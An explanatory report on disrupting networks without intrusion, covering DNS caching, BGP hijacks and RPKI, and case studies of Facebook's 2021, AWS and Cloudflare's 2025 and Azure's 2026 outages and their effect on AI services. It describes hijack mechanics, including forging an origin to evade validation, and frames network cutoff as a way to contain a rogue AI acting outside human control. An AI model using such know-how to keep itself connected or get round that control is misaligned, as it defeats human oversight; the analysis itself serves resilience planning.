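# Disrupting networks without breaking into them, and what it would do to a distributed AI

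## What it means to break a network without entering it

Network disruption means making a computer system unreachable or unusable without breaking into it. The attacker doesn't read the victim's files or give commands to its machines, which may keep running normally while their users, or the other machines they work with, can't reach them. The better-known kind of attack is penetration, in which an attacker gains unauthorised access to a system and can then read, change or command it.

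Security engineers distinguish disruption from penetration using three properties a system should have. A system has confidentiality if only the right people can read its data, integrity if only the right people can change it, and availability if those people can use the system when they need it. Disruption takes away availability and leaves the other two intact. Penetration endangers all three, since an intruder who controls a machine can also switch it off.

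Most disruption affects equipment outside the victim's network that other organisations run and nearly everyone on the internet shares. A single request from a laptop to a website passes through most kinds of this equipment.

### From a name to an address

Computers on the internet find one another by IP address, a number such as 192.0.2.10. People mostly use names such as www.example.com, and the Domain Name System (DNS) turns the names into addresses. When someone types a name into a browser, the browser checks its memory for a recent answer, and then the operating system does the same. If neither has one, the computer sends a query to a recursive resolver, a server that looks up addresses for many users. An internet provider or a company such as Google usually runs the resolver.

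Cloudflare's *What is DNS?* describes what happens if the resolver has nothing stored either. The resolver queries a root server, which returns the address of the servers for .com. A .com server returns the address of the authoritative server for example.com, the machine that holds the actual record. The authoritative server returns the IP address, and the resolver passes it to the laptop.

A resolver seldom goes through the whole chain, because it caches (keeps for a while) the answers it has fetched. Every record has a time-to-live, or TTL, which the internet standards body IETF defines as the time a resolver may keep the record before it should consult the source again. The domain's administrator sets the TTL. Mockapetris (1987), in *Domain Names*, the original design of the system, expected TTLs on the order of days for a typical host. Many large services now choose minutes so that they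 can move traffic quickly between sets of machines.

The shorter the TTL, the sooner users lose access when the authoritative servers fail. If the TTL is one hour and a resolver fetches the record at 11:50, its users notice nothing until 12:50, even if all the domain's authoritative servers go offline at noon. If the TTL were a day, and resolvers had fetched their copies at evenly spread times, only about one copy in twelve would expire during a two-hour outage. With a TTL of five minutes, every copy would expire within five minutes. Caching can also prolong an outage, because resolvers store failures as well as answers, so a name may keep failing for some users for a while after the repair.

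The root servers are a fairly poor target. Twelve organisations run them, according to the operators' *FAQ*. Resolvers can keep the root's records for up to two days, and typically fewer than 1% of queries need a new contact with the root. The Internet Society counts more than 1,900 root server instances. They rely on anycast, in which machines in many places share one address and the network delivers each query to one of them. An ordinary company's names have much less redundancy. The 1987 design requires only two servers for each zone (the part of the name space that one organisation manages), and if both are in the same network, they can become unreachable together.

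### From an address to a route

Once the laptop has the address, its packets of data must cross networks that belong to many owners. A network under one operator that presents a single routing policy to the rest of the internet is called an autonomous system (AS). Internet providers, cloud companies and universities all run them. Huston (2026), in *BGP in 2025*, counted about 77,900 at the start of 2026. Together they announced about 1,050,000 prefixes (blocks of IP addresses announced as a unit) in IPv4, the older and still dominant address system.

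Autonomous systems use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which prefixes they can reach. When a router receives an announcement from a neighbouring network, it compares the new route with those it already has for that prefix. If the new route is better, the router adopts it and announces it to its own neighbours. Each announcement lists the autonomous systems along the path. Routers apply their operator's preferences first, and among equally preferred routes they usually choose the one with the shortest list.

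*A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006) lists three ways a route can be removed: the router that announced it sends an explicit withdrawal, that router announces a replacement, or the connection between two routers closes, which cancels everything they had announced to each other. A router that loses its preferred route switches to the best of the others it has stored. If there are none, it passes the withdrawal on, and the prefix disappears from the internet one neighbour at a time.

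Nobody runs this system as a whole. *Analysis of a route leak* (2025), from APNIC, the registry that hands out IP addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes how a network can join without permission and leave without notice. The routing table has no master copy, and each router has a slightly different view of it.

The most important rule for attacks on routing is that when two prefixes both contain a packet's destination, the router follows the more specific one, meaning the smaller block of addresses. An example with two overlapping prefixes, from a range that the internet's administrators reserve for testing, shows the effect.

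An IPv4 address has 32 binary digits, and the number after the slash in a prefix is how many of them are fixed. AS64500, the rightful holder, announces 198.18.0.0/23. That leaves 9 digits free, so the block contains 2^9 = 512 addresses, from 198.18.0.0 to 198.18.1.255. AS64510, which has no right to any of them, announces the upper half, 198.18.1.0/24, which contains 2^8 = 256 addresses. A packet for 198.18.0.10 matches only the /23 and goes to AS64500. A packet for 198.18.1.10 matches both prefixes, so every router that has accepted the more specific /24 sends it to AS64510, even if AS64500 is much closer. Once AS64510 withdraws the /24, the traffic follows the /23 to AS64500 again.

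This is a BGP hijack, an unauthorised announcement of someone else's prefix that draws their traffic away. A January 2025 draft guide to BGP security from NIST, the US standards agency, contrasts it with a hijacker announcing a prefix of exactly the same size. In that case, only networks closer to the hijacker, counted in autonomous systems along the path, take the false route. The resulting partial outage can be confusing to diagnose because the site works from one city and fails from another.

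### Signed records and their limits

BGP cannot check whether a network may announce a prefix, so a separate system, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), provides a way to do so. The holder of a prefix publishes a signed record, called a route origin authorisation (ROA), naming the AS that may originate the prefix and, optionally, the smallest block within it that the AS may announce. A network that uses route origin validation compares each incoming announcement with these records. The announcement is valid if it matches a record, invalid if records cover the prefix but the origin is wrong or the block is too small, and "not found" if no record covers the prefix. NIST recommends rejecting invalid routes, but each operator decides whether to do so. In the example above, a record authorising AS64500 to announce the /23 and nothing smaller would make the hijacker's /24 invalid because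 it has the wrong origin and is too small.

The protection therefore depends on some people signing routes and others rejecting invalid ones. Signing has spread faster. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reported that 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid in February 2026 and 37.7% had no signed record to check against, while only 26.6% of measurement points had support for validation. The share of signed routes has probably risen since then. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*, a July 2026 analysis by a network-monitoring company, found that signed coverage of Chinese routes had grown from 4% to 81% since April.

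The low figure for rejection somewhat understates its effect, because several of the largest networks do reject invalid routes, and they connect many of the others. Kentik finds that invalid routes rarely spread beyond a third of the internet. In May 2025 the American provider Cox announced 4,651 extra routes by mistake. APNIC calculated that all but seven were invalid. Networks that filter on validity did not accept the invalid ones. A hijacker whose route reached a third of the internet could still cut off many users.

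A deliberate hijacker can also evade origin validation in a way that a careless engineer would not stumble on. The check looks only at the network that supposedly originated the route, so the hijacker can write the rightful owner's number into the announcement. The planned remedy is another signed record, called ASPA, that lists the networks an AS uses as its providers. *RPKI's 2025 Year in Review* (Snijders, 2026) found such records for about 0.5% of autonomous systems. Neither check covers withdrawn routes. When the power failed across Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, about 5,500 routes disappeared from the routing table for a day, and there was no false announcement to reject. Signing can also cause outages. Kentik reports that a faulty record for North Korea's four IPv4 prefixes took the whole country offline.

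APNIC's *Beyond origin validation* (2026) predicts that attackers will drift towards whatever nobody validates, based on an economic argument rather than a count of attacks. In one of its examples, a single /29 allocation in IPv6, the newer and far larger address system, contains 2^19 = 524,288 blocks of size /48, while the whole IPv6 routing table has about 219,000 entries. A network that announced all of its blocks separately could more than triple the table. Routers have a fixed amount of fast memory for routes and a limited capacity to process changes. According to Huston, a router that receives updates faster than it can handle them can drop some, then keep advertising prefixes that are no longer reachable or send packets round in loops. Operators can cap the number of prefixes they accept from a neighbour, but they set the caps loosely to avoid blocking legitimate growth.

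### Fibre and buildings

The routes run over physical links, mostly glass fibres that carry pulses of light. The fibres meet in data centres and at internet exchange points (IXPs), sites where many networks exchange traffic. Submarine cables carry nearly all the traffic between continents, and ships' anchors and other accidents sometimes cut them.

Routes that look separate in BGP may share a building, a duct or a cable. On 7 July 2025 a fire in the Ramses telephone exchange in Cairo killed four people and disrupted internet service across Egypt. Huston could see the disruption in the global routing table as a sudden anomaly in four Egyptian networks. Even the root servers have a mild form of this problem. The Internet Society notes that exchange points and data centres are attractive places to install a root server because they are well connected, but servers that share the last stretch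 of equipment can fail together.

### Routes, names, capacity and links

Disruptions differ in what fails, and with it in what goes on working.

| What fails | Typical cause | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | A network withdraws its prefixes, or another network hijacks them | The machines and the cables, though packets go astray |
| Names | Authoritative servers stop answering, or someone removes the records | Connections by IP address, and cached names until the TTL runs out |
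| Capacity | A DDoS (distributed denial-of-service) attack, in which many machines send more traffic or requests than a target can handle | Names and routes stay correct, but honest requests queue or get lost |
| Physical links | A cut cable, a fire, a power failure | Any other path that exists and has room |

One failure often causes another. When a cable is cut, its traffic moves to the remaining cables, which may then run out of capacity. In Facebook's October 2021 outage, the company's routers withdrew the routes to its DNS servers, so its domain names stopped resolving. Martinho and Strickx recorded the failed lookups from outside the company in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*.

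Disruption and penetration sometimes overlap. A hijacker who receives someone else's traffic can throw it away, which is pure disruption. The hijacker can also read whatever the sender left unencrypted, or set up an imposter server to collect passwords or deliver malicious software, both of which NIST lists among the consequences of a hijack. The false route is then a first step towards penetration. An intruder who has taken over one company's router can also use it to disrupt another company that nobody has broken into.

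Accidents like those at Cox and Facebook show that a failure is possible and how far it spreads. They are much weaker evidence of how hard it would be for an outsider to cause the same failure on purpose. Both companies caused their own accidents, and an engineer with legitimate access can do things that an outsider cannot.

### An AI in several places

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and computers then run the finished model to produce answers. A distributed AI is trained, or has copies running, at several sites connected by networks. The term covers three arrangements, and a broken link does different damage in each.

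In training across sites, data centres in different places each process a share of the data and periodically combine their changes so that they all have the same weights. This requires heavy traffic between sites, and a site that drops out may leave the others waiting unless the designers have arranged for them to continue without it. Users are not involved, so losing a website's domain name would hardly matter.

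A large chatbot company copes with demand by serving one model from several sites. Each site typically holds complete copies of the weights, and a user's request goes to one copy, so the sites depend little on each other from minute to minute. If one site goes offline, the others can take over its users as far as their spare capacity allows. The connection to the public matters far more than the connections between sites, because a failure of domain names or routing could cut off every customer while the model kept running in all its data centres.

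Coordinating copies are many running instances of a model that divide up a task and exchange messages about it. Their messages may be small compared with training traffic, but the joint plan depends on them. The danger is a partition, which splits the network into parts that cannot communicate. Copies on both sides keep working with increasingly outdated information about the other side, and they may repeat or undo each other's work.

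The risks also depend on the kind of link. A stranger's BGP announcement can't divert traffic on private fibre that a company owns between its data centres, though a digger can still cut the fibre. Copies of the AI that communicate over the public internet are exposed to every failure in the table.

This bears on whether human attackers find it easier to disrupt networks than to break into them, given that so much of the shared equipment accepts announcements and traffic from strangers. It also bears on how much disruption would degrade a distributed AI. The second question matters to companies that depend on such systems and to people planning for a rogue AI, meaning an AI system acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Cutting a rogue AI's connections is one of the few responses that would not require getting inside it.

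## Facebook's disappearance from the internet in October 2021

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline around the world for six to seven hours. A command issued inside Facebook during routine maintenance, not an attack, had shut down the network that joins its data centres. The company's DNS servers then withdrew the routes that the rest of the internet used to reach them. In *Facebook's historic outage, explained*, Madory (2021) called it the largest communications outage in history, based on Facebook's claim to have 3.5 billion users.

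Facebook (2021) published a post-mortem the next day, *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage*. It covers the causes but has no clock times, which come from outside companies that monitor the internet.

### A command that disconnected every data centre

Facebook connects its data centres with tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable, a network it calls the backbone. Some of these sites are huge buildings that store the data and do the heavy computing, while others are small facilities that link the backbone to the public internet. When someone opens the Facebook app, the request goes to the nearest small facility, which passes it over the backbone to a large data centre and sends back the reply.

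Engineers often take part of the backbone offline to repair a fibre, add capacity or update a router's software. During one such job, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity took down all its connections. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.

Facebook has released little else about the command. *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, an article in Communications of the ACM, reports that a spokesman had nothing to add about the audit tool. The best clue is the title of a conference talk by Francois Richard of Meta, as the company is now called: *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022). Draining a router means moving traffic off it so that engineers can work on it. Draining one router is harmless because the others carry its traffic, but if all of them drain at once, the traffic has nowhere to go.

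### DNS servers that withdrew their own routes

The small facilities also housed Facebook's authoritative DNS servers. Each server kept checking whether it could reach the data centres. If it couldn't, it stopped announcing its address over BGP, because a lost connection usually meant something was wrong at the server's own site. When the backbone failed, the servers at every site failed the check and withdrew the routes that led to them, even though they were still running.

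Other network engineers found this design odd, and one asked on their mailing list why a DNS server should affect routes at all. Petach (2021), in *DNS pulling BGP routes?*, replied that it is normal and useful. If a digger cut the fibre to one small facility and its DNS server kept answering, nearby users would be sent to machines that could load the fixed parts of a page but not fetch anything from the data centres, and the page would hang. If the server withdraws its route instead, those users' queries go to the next-nearest site, which still works. The design assumes that the sites won't all lose contact with the data centres at the same time. Petach had helped to design a similar system in which a few central sites kept announcing their addresses whatever the check found.

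Three sets of measurements from outside Facebook show how quickly its domain names stopped resolving. In *Facebook Outage Analysis*, Medina (2021) used automated tests that tried to reach Facebook from many places. In *Facebook Down and Out in BGPlay*, Davies replayed the BGP messages that a European monitoring project had collected. Martinho and Strickx observed the outage from Cloudflare, which runs a large public resolver.

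| Time (UTC) | What observers recorded |
|---|---|
| 15:39 | Traffic from Facebook starts to collapse (Madory), and Facebook withdraws hundreds of routes, most of which return almost at once (Medina) |
| 15:40 | Users begin to get DNS errors (Medina) |
| About 15:50 | facebook.com stops resolving at Cloudflare (Martinho and Strickx) |
| 15:51 | Cloudflare's engineers open an incident, worried that their own resolver is at fault (Martinho and Strickx) |
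| 15:53:47 | The last route to the prefix of one DNS server disappears (Davies) |
| About 21:00 | Routes begin to come back (Martinho and Strickx) |
| 21:11 | The recovering routes falter briefly (Davies) |
| 21:20 | facebook.com resolves again at Cloudflare (Martinho and Strickx) |
| 22:45 | Most users can reach Facebook (Medina) |

The early times differ partly because the withdrawals took time to spread. Medina estimates that some internet providers saw them immediately and others up to ten minutes later.

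Most of Facebook's routes survived. In the routing table of Cogent, a large carrier, Medina found 309 Facebook prefixes at noon, before the outage, and 259 at 16:00, during it. Nearly all the missing prefixes covered DNS servers. One surviving prefix covered a larger block that included two of the four DNS server addresses. With the more specific routes gone, other networks followed the route for the larger block and delivered their queries to the edge of Facebook's network, where a router dropped them.

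That detail suggests that the missing routes were not the main problem. In *DNS pulling BGP routes?*, Herrin (2021) argued that Facebook was down as soon as the links between its data centres failed, and that withdrawing the DNS routes made no difference. Medina's tests support this, because they recorded connection errors just before DNS failed and again after it returned. Even a user who had the right address would have reached a small facility that was cut off from the data centres.

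### Why the names vanished so fast

Facebook set lifetimes of one to five minutes on its DNS records, according to Verisign's *Observations on Resolver Behavior During DNS Outages*, so five minutes into the outage every resolver that respected them had discarded its copies. If the lifetimes had been a day, about three quarters of the copies would have outlasted the outage.

Moving Facebook's DNS records to an outside company during the outage would not have restored them for everyone right away. Medina found that resolvers could keep the .com servers' list of Facebook's DNS servers for 48 hours, so some users would have kept querying the unreachable servers for up to two days. Outside hosting therefore has to be arranged beforehand. Amazon at the time kept the records for amazon.com with two outside DNS companies, and APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook’s Mistakes* recommends at least spreading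 DNS servers over more than one autonomous system. This would have kept Facebook's names resolving, but to addresses on a network that couldn't serve anyone.

### A flood of repeated queries

Facebook's failure sent a surge of traffic to unrelated companies. A resolver that got no response from one Facebook DNS server tried the other three. It then returned an error code that could also mean the resolver was faulty, so the user's device sent the same query to any other resolvers it was configured to use. Apps retried automatically, and people reloaded pages and restarted apps on their phones.

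Resolvers also queried the .com servers again for the location of Facebook's DNS servers, although the answer hadn't changed. Verisign, which runs the .com and .net servers, normally receives about 7,000 queries a second for Facebook's three main domains. During the outage it received up to 900,000 a second. Queries from Google's resolvers rose about 7,000-fold and those from Cloudflare's about 2,000-fold. The total was still climbing when the outage ended, and Verisign could not fully explain why.

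*What happened on the Internet during the Facebook outage*, by Martinho and Zejnilovic at Cloudflare, reports about 60 times the usual number of failure responses, and over 300 times the usual number for encrypted DNS queries. According to Bill Woodcock, who runs the non-profit Packet Clearing House, stray DNS traffic rose 40% worldwide (Krebs on Security, 2021).

The harm to others was much smaller than one would expect from these numbers. Verisign kept answering normally, and Cloudflare still handled the vast majority of queries in about 10 milliseconds. Websites with Facebook buttons, comments or advertisements did slow down. Martinho and Zejnilovic looked at about 400 such sites and found that pages took 1.5 times as long to load. The big DNS operators had a lot of spare capacity, but a small one might well have failed under a hundredfold increase in queries.

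Verisign had deliberately produced the same effect earlier that year. It had taken over the domain names that criminals used to control a botnet, a collection of infected computers, and it set its servers to return an error for one of the names. Queries for that name rose from about 50 a second to 60,000. Retries by resolvers can therefore cause a flood even when the domain is obscure. In 2021 the standards allowed resolvers to store such a failure for a while before retrying, but didn't require it. IETF's *Negative Caching of DNS Resolution Failures*, a December 2023 standard that cites the Facebook outage, made it compulsory. Resolvers had been slow to change as of February 2024, when Verisign reported that repeat queries after failures still made up 2.5% to 5% of the traffic to its .com and .net servers.

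### Why it took six hours to undo one command

Facebook's engineers could presumably have reversed the command quickly if they had been able to reach the routers. But they normally worked on the data centres over the same network that had just failed, and their out-of-band network, a separate set of connections for managing equipment when the main network is down, was unavailable too. The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools they would have used to find the fault.

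Facebook hasn't explained why the out-of-band network failed. In a mailing-list exchange that Chapman (2021) continued in *FB Outage AAR I*, George Metz guessed that engineers needed Facebook's DNS to look up the addresses of the out-of-band equipment. *Circular Dependencies Considered Harmful* (2021) suggests that the out-of-band network may instead have relied on central login servers that had become unreachable. Either would be a circular dependency, since fixing the outage would have required a service that the outage had made unreachable.

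The company therefore had to send people to the data centres. Most staff were working from home because of the pandemic. Some who were at the offices couldn't get through the doors because their digital badges had stopped working, according to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished. Security engineers couldn't reach the server areas to see what was wrong. Workplace, the company's internal messaging system, was also down, so staff organised themselves on Zoom, LinkedIn and Discord. A small team went to the data centre in Santa Clara, California, to try a manual reset.

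Even with people on site, progress was slow. Facebook had made its data centres hard to enter and its routers hard to modify even in person, so engineers had to go through special procedures to get access. Its post-mortem acknowledges that these defences against intruders prolonged an outage that no intruder had caused. Facebook considers the added security worth a slower recovery, because it needs the security every day and expects such outages to be rare.

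The last part of the delay was deliberate. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts as their machines fell idle. If all the users had returned at once, the jump in demand could have damaged electrical systems or overwhelmed the caches that normally handle most requests in place of the main databases. Engineers therefore raised the load in steps. They had practised this in Facebook's "storm drills", which take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline to test the rest of the system, but they had never practised losing the backbone. Madory still saw a sharp rise in delays as perhaps a billion people tried to reconnect to WhatsApp.

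According to measurements from outside Facebook, routes began to return about 5 hours and 20 minutes into the outage, and most users were back an hour and three quarters later. So engineers spent roughly three quarters of the outage finding the fault and getting to the equipment, and the rest on the careful restart.

### Could an outsider have done it?

The outage showed that one command can disconnect billions of people, and it is often cited as an example of the internet's fragility. During the outage, Krebs on Security pointed out that the change had to have come from inside the company, because Facebook manages its own routing records. The routers that received the command accept commands only from Facebook's own staff and systems, so an outsider would have had to break in and obtain privileged access first.

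Johnny Young, a security expert formerly at IBM, told Communications of the ACM that a hacker who had breached the network could take all of it down with a single router command. He is probably right, but the breach is likely to be the hard part. In this report's terms, the attack would be penetration followed by disruption. In the same article, Fred Cohen, a veteran security researcher, called Facebook negligent and said that no single act should have such large consequences, whoever commits it.

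An outsider without access could try to imitate part of the outage by hijacking the DNS servers' prefixes or flooding the servers with traffic. Medina mentions an example of each at other companies, the 2018 hijack of Amazon's DNS service and the 2016 DDoS attack on the DNS company Dyn. But if Herrin is right, Facebook's missing DNS routes were a symptom of the backbone failure, which caused most of the damage. A hijack would have left the backbone and the internal tools that depended on it running, so engineers could have started work on the problem from their desks. To make the DNS servers withdraw their own routes, an outsider would have had to disconnect every small facility from the data centres at nearly the same moment, which would have meant cutting a great many cables.

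Insider accidents are also common because insiders constantly change things. APNIC Labs calls configuration changes the most frequent cause of service faults. In 2019 Google lost part of its network for about four hours after a maintenance job switched off the machines that controlled it, and Medina notes that Google's engineers, too, needed the failed network to reach those machines. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) compares Facebook's outage with one on 14 July 2025, when a dormant configuration error took Cloudflare's public resolver offline for 62 minutes. A long list of such cases is good evidence that operators often break their own networks, but little evidence of how often an outsider could.

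The accident understates the danger in one way, because nobody was working against Facebook's engineers once they reached the routers. An intruder with the same access could have erased configurations or changed passwords first, and the repair might then have taken days. The case is therefore more alarming as a guide to what a successful intruder or a malicious employee could do than to what someone outside the network could do.

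### Keeping a separate way in

The standard remedy is a management network that shares as little as possible with the network it controls. Elegant Network's *How to Not Cut Off The Branch You're Sitting On* describes the usual form, in which each router has an extra port that connects to its control processor and bypasses the chips that forward ordinary traffic. Engineers can then log in and undo a mistake even if the router has stopped forwarding traffic.

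Facebook had such a network, so owning one is not enough. APNIC Labs argues that the network needs its own cables, routes and domain names. By the same reasoning, the login servers and door locks should not depend on the main network either. All this costs money, and intruders could also use the engineers' second way in, so it needs guarding as carefully as the first. The only convincing test is to switch off the main network and see whether people can still get in.

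Facebook said it would strengthen its testing, drills and overall resilience, and look for ways to simulate the loss of the backbone. In its post-mortem, the company did not specifically commit to rebuilding the out-of-band network or to letting some DNS servers keep their routes when isolated, as Petach's design did. Richard's talk a year later covered the company's disaster-recovery tools and its continuous checking of the systems that support a repair.

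Meta now divides the backbone between its data centres into eight parallel networks, or planes, each of which connects all the regions. *Express Lane to Efficiency and Reliability* (Iqbal, Neganov and colleagues, 2026) describes each plane as isolated, so a failure or a faulty update in one should leave the other seven working. The division seems to predate the outage, since the paper discusses its strains from June 2021 onwards. If so, it offered no protection against a command that reached every router, because separate planes help only if no single tool can change them all at once.

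The same backbone now carries large amounts of AI traffic, including training data and saved copies of models. Iqbal and colleagues report that demand has grown faster than Meta can add capacity, which leaves less spare capacity to absorb a failure. A repeat of the 2021 command would stop any training run that needed to exchange data constantly between regions and cut users off from the copies of a model still running in the data centres.

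## The AWS and Cloudflare failures of late 2025

Facebook ran its own network and DNS, but most online services, including the best-known AI services, rent part of theirs from a few large providers. A provider's mistake can therefore take them offline. On 20 October 2025 the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) accidentally emptied the DNS record of one of its databases. On 18 November a faulty file stopped much of Cloudflare's network, which handles traffic for about 20% of the world's websites. Both accidents cut people off from AI services, although OpenAI's models kept running throughout the second.

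### How AWS emptied its own DNS record

AWS groups its data centres into regions, and the failure began in the one in northern Virginia. Customers rent virtual machines through AWS's EC2 service and store data in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

DynamoDB's single domain name points to a large, changing set of load balancers, machines that spread requests over many servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two programs that keep the DNS records up to date. The DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each name and how much traffic each should get. The DNS Enactor applies the plan by changing the records. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate parts of the region, so that one can fail without stopping the updates.

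Two of those copies interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began applying it, one name at a time. Unusual delays held it up.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. The second Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it to every name.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and that check was now out of date.
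4. The second Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and all the IP addresses for that name disappeared.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. Rechecking the plan's age before each change would probably have prevented it, as would a rule against deleting a plan in use. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying a new plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

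The DNS record disappeared at 06:48 UTC. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the records at 09:25. Customers could reconnect by 09:40, as cached answers expired. AWS's account gives no sign of a fault in the database itself. Customers who kept copies of their tables in other regions could still use them, but changes were slow to copy between those regions and Virginia.

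### Why services kept failing after the record returned

AWS needed almost twelve more hours to recover fully, mainly because it could not reliably start new virtual machines. A management system holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary record that the server is under its control. It renews the lease every few minutes with a check that needs DynamoDB. The leases gradually ran out while DynamoDB was unreachable, and the system doesn't place new virtual machines on a server without a lease.

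When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew leases across a large number of servers. The attempts took so long that they timed out and went back in the queue, which made it longer. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 11:14 they limited incoming requests and began restarting parts of the system to clear the queues, and by 12:28 every server had a lease again.

The new machines then had trouble connecting to the network, because another system had a backlog of network settings to send out. As a result, the load balancers' automatic health checks could fail when a new machine had not received its settings, then succeed a little later. Each failure removed equipment from DNS, even though it might have been working. Engineers stopped some of these removals at 16:36, which brought the healthy equipment back into use.

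| Time on 20 October (UTC) | Length | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:48–09:40 | 2 h 52 min | Connections to DynamoDB |
| 06:48–17:36 | 10 h 48 min | Starting new virtual machines, although some launches succeeded from 12:28 |
| 12:30–21:09 | 8 h 39 min | Some connections through load balancers |
| 17:37–20:50 | 3 h 13 min | Network connections of some newly started machines |

According to AWS, virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout, but some services built on them did not. Redshift, a data-analysis service, replaces a machine if its login credentials expire. During the outage, credentials expired and the replacements couldn't start, which left some customers' systems unusable until 11:05 the next day, more than 25 hours after the DNS repair. For about an hour and a half, some Redshift customers in every AWS region also couldn't run queries, because the software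 checked their accounts through a service in Virginia.

### The AI services that failed in October

Perplexity, an AI search company, has the clearest record. Pingoru's *Perplexity incident* (2025) reproduces its status notices, which show that its website and its API (the interface that other companies' software uses) had problems for 3 hours and 2 minutes. The problems began six minutes after the DNS record disappeared. IsDown's *Outage in Perplexity* (2025) lists a second incident, which affected only the website, started at 15:53 and lasted about five hours. Perplexity connected it to the earlier AWS failure. The timing fits the trouble with new machines and load balancers, but the notices don't identify which component was at fault.

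The evidence for other AI services is thinner. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reports that the failure affected Amazon's assistant Alexa+ and that users lost access to ChatGPT, but it doesn't establish which part of ChatGPT failed. The timing of an outage is also weak evidence that AWS caused it. For example, Anthropic's chatbot site, claude.ai, went down for eight minutes that evening, but Anthropic's *Claude.ai is unavailable* (2025) attributes this to a faulty update to a proxy.

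### How one file stopped Cloudflare's proxies

When someone visits a website that uses Cloudflare, their request goes first to one of Cloudflare's proxies. The proxy screens the request for attacks, then answers it from a stored copy or forwards it to the site's own servers. If the proxy fails, the visitor gets an error page even if those servers are working.

One of the proxy's modules uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits, called features, that it should consider. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

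Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC on 18 November. The query that generates the file asked for the columns of a certain table without specifying which database to look in. Before the change it found the table in one database. Afterwards it could see a second database as well, and it returned duplicates. The module normally used about 60 features and had reserved memory for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the program crashed because it had no code to handle the error. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, which doesn't quite explain how 60 features became more than 200.)

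Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy at the time. The new version returned errors, while the old one kept passing traffic but gave every request a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots also turned away real people.

The failure was hard to diagnose because the network kept failing and recovering. Cloudflare was changing the permissions gradually, so whether a file was good or bad depended on which part of the database cluster had run the query. Engineers suspected a DDoS attack, perhaps by Aisuru, a botnet behind several recent ones. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down as well, which made an attack seem more likely. Errors had started at 11:28, but the engineers were not confident that the file was to blame until 13:37. They sent out a good file at 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

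ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company, saw from outside that Cloudflare's servers were responding with errors. Visitors could still connect to the servers, so routes, names and cables were all working. The failure was in a shared front end, a layer of software that requests to many unrelated websites pass through.

Most website owners who weren't already logged in to Cloudflare's control panel could not get in to bypass Cloudflare temporarily. The login page used Turnstile, a Cloudflare tool for checking that a visitor is human, and Turnstile had failed too, so these owners, like Facebook's engineers, needed the broken system to work around the failure.

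### ChatGPT failed in the browser but worked on phones

OpenAI published an account of its own outage that day. Between about 11:30 and 14:40 UTC, some people got errors when they opened the browser version of ChatGPT, the video service Sora, OpenAI's developer site or its main website. The iPhone and Android apps kept working, and so did the API and the systems behind it. OpenAI blames an unnamed networking provider, but the times and the description closely match Cloudflare's failure.

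Some people therefore couldn't use the models on a laptop but could use the same models on their phones. Some of the errors had the code 403, which means that a server refuses a request. One would expect this code if Cloudflare's old proxy mistook people for bots, although OpenAI doesn't give this explanation.

Anthropic's notices are less detailed. The copy in IsDown's *Outage in Claude* (2025) lists only claude.ai as affected, from 12:03 to 15:20, and gives an outside vendor as the cause. The API is not listed, so it probably kept working. The two AI companies each reported a little over three hours of downtime. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) gives about five and a half hours, which is how long Cloudflare took to recover completely.

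### A failure between data centres in July 2026

An outage on 23 July 2026 reached deeper into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI reports that some users of ChatGPT, the API and its coding agent Codex had errors or delays between 14:44 and 21:26 UTC. An infrastructure provider had removed routes into and out of one of its regions during maintenance. OpenAI again doesn't name the provider, but Microsoft's Azure cloud had the same kind of failure in its West US region, starting in the same minute.

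Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) quotes Microsoft's review of the outage. Microsoft had planned to repair a single optical device, but a bug extended the job to every optical device that connected one data centre to the outside. A safety check was meant to keep one of two redundant paths open, but it assessed each device separately and didn't account for the effect of isolating them all. The automatic recovery system detected the failure and tried to undo it, but it needed the connection that had just been lost.

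Barua's *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* notes that traffic that stayed inside the region was not affected. OpenAI was still disrupted because its services call one another across regions, partly over private links, and those calls failed or timed out. Barua also found that some database clusters run by MongoDB had trouble communicating internally and listed machines as down when they were not. Software often can't tell a failed machine from one it has lost contact with, and programs that share work across sites have the same problem.

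OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic to other regions after 65 minutes. OpenAI reports that a similar move had ended a smaller outage within an hour four days earlier. This time, after Microsoft had restored the network at 18:26, the provider's automatic DDoS protection switched on in additional regions and dropped traffic there. OpenAI's account doesn't explain what set it off, but the rerouted or returning traffic may have looked like an attack. Engineers had to ask the provider to lift the protection.

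### Logins and account checks can fail while the model runs

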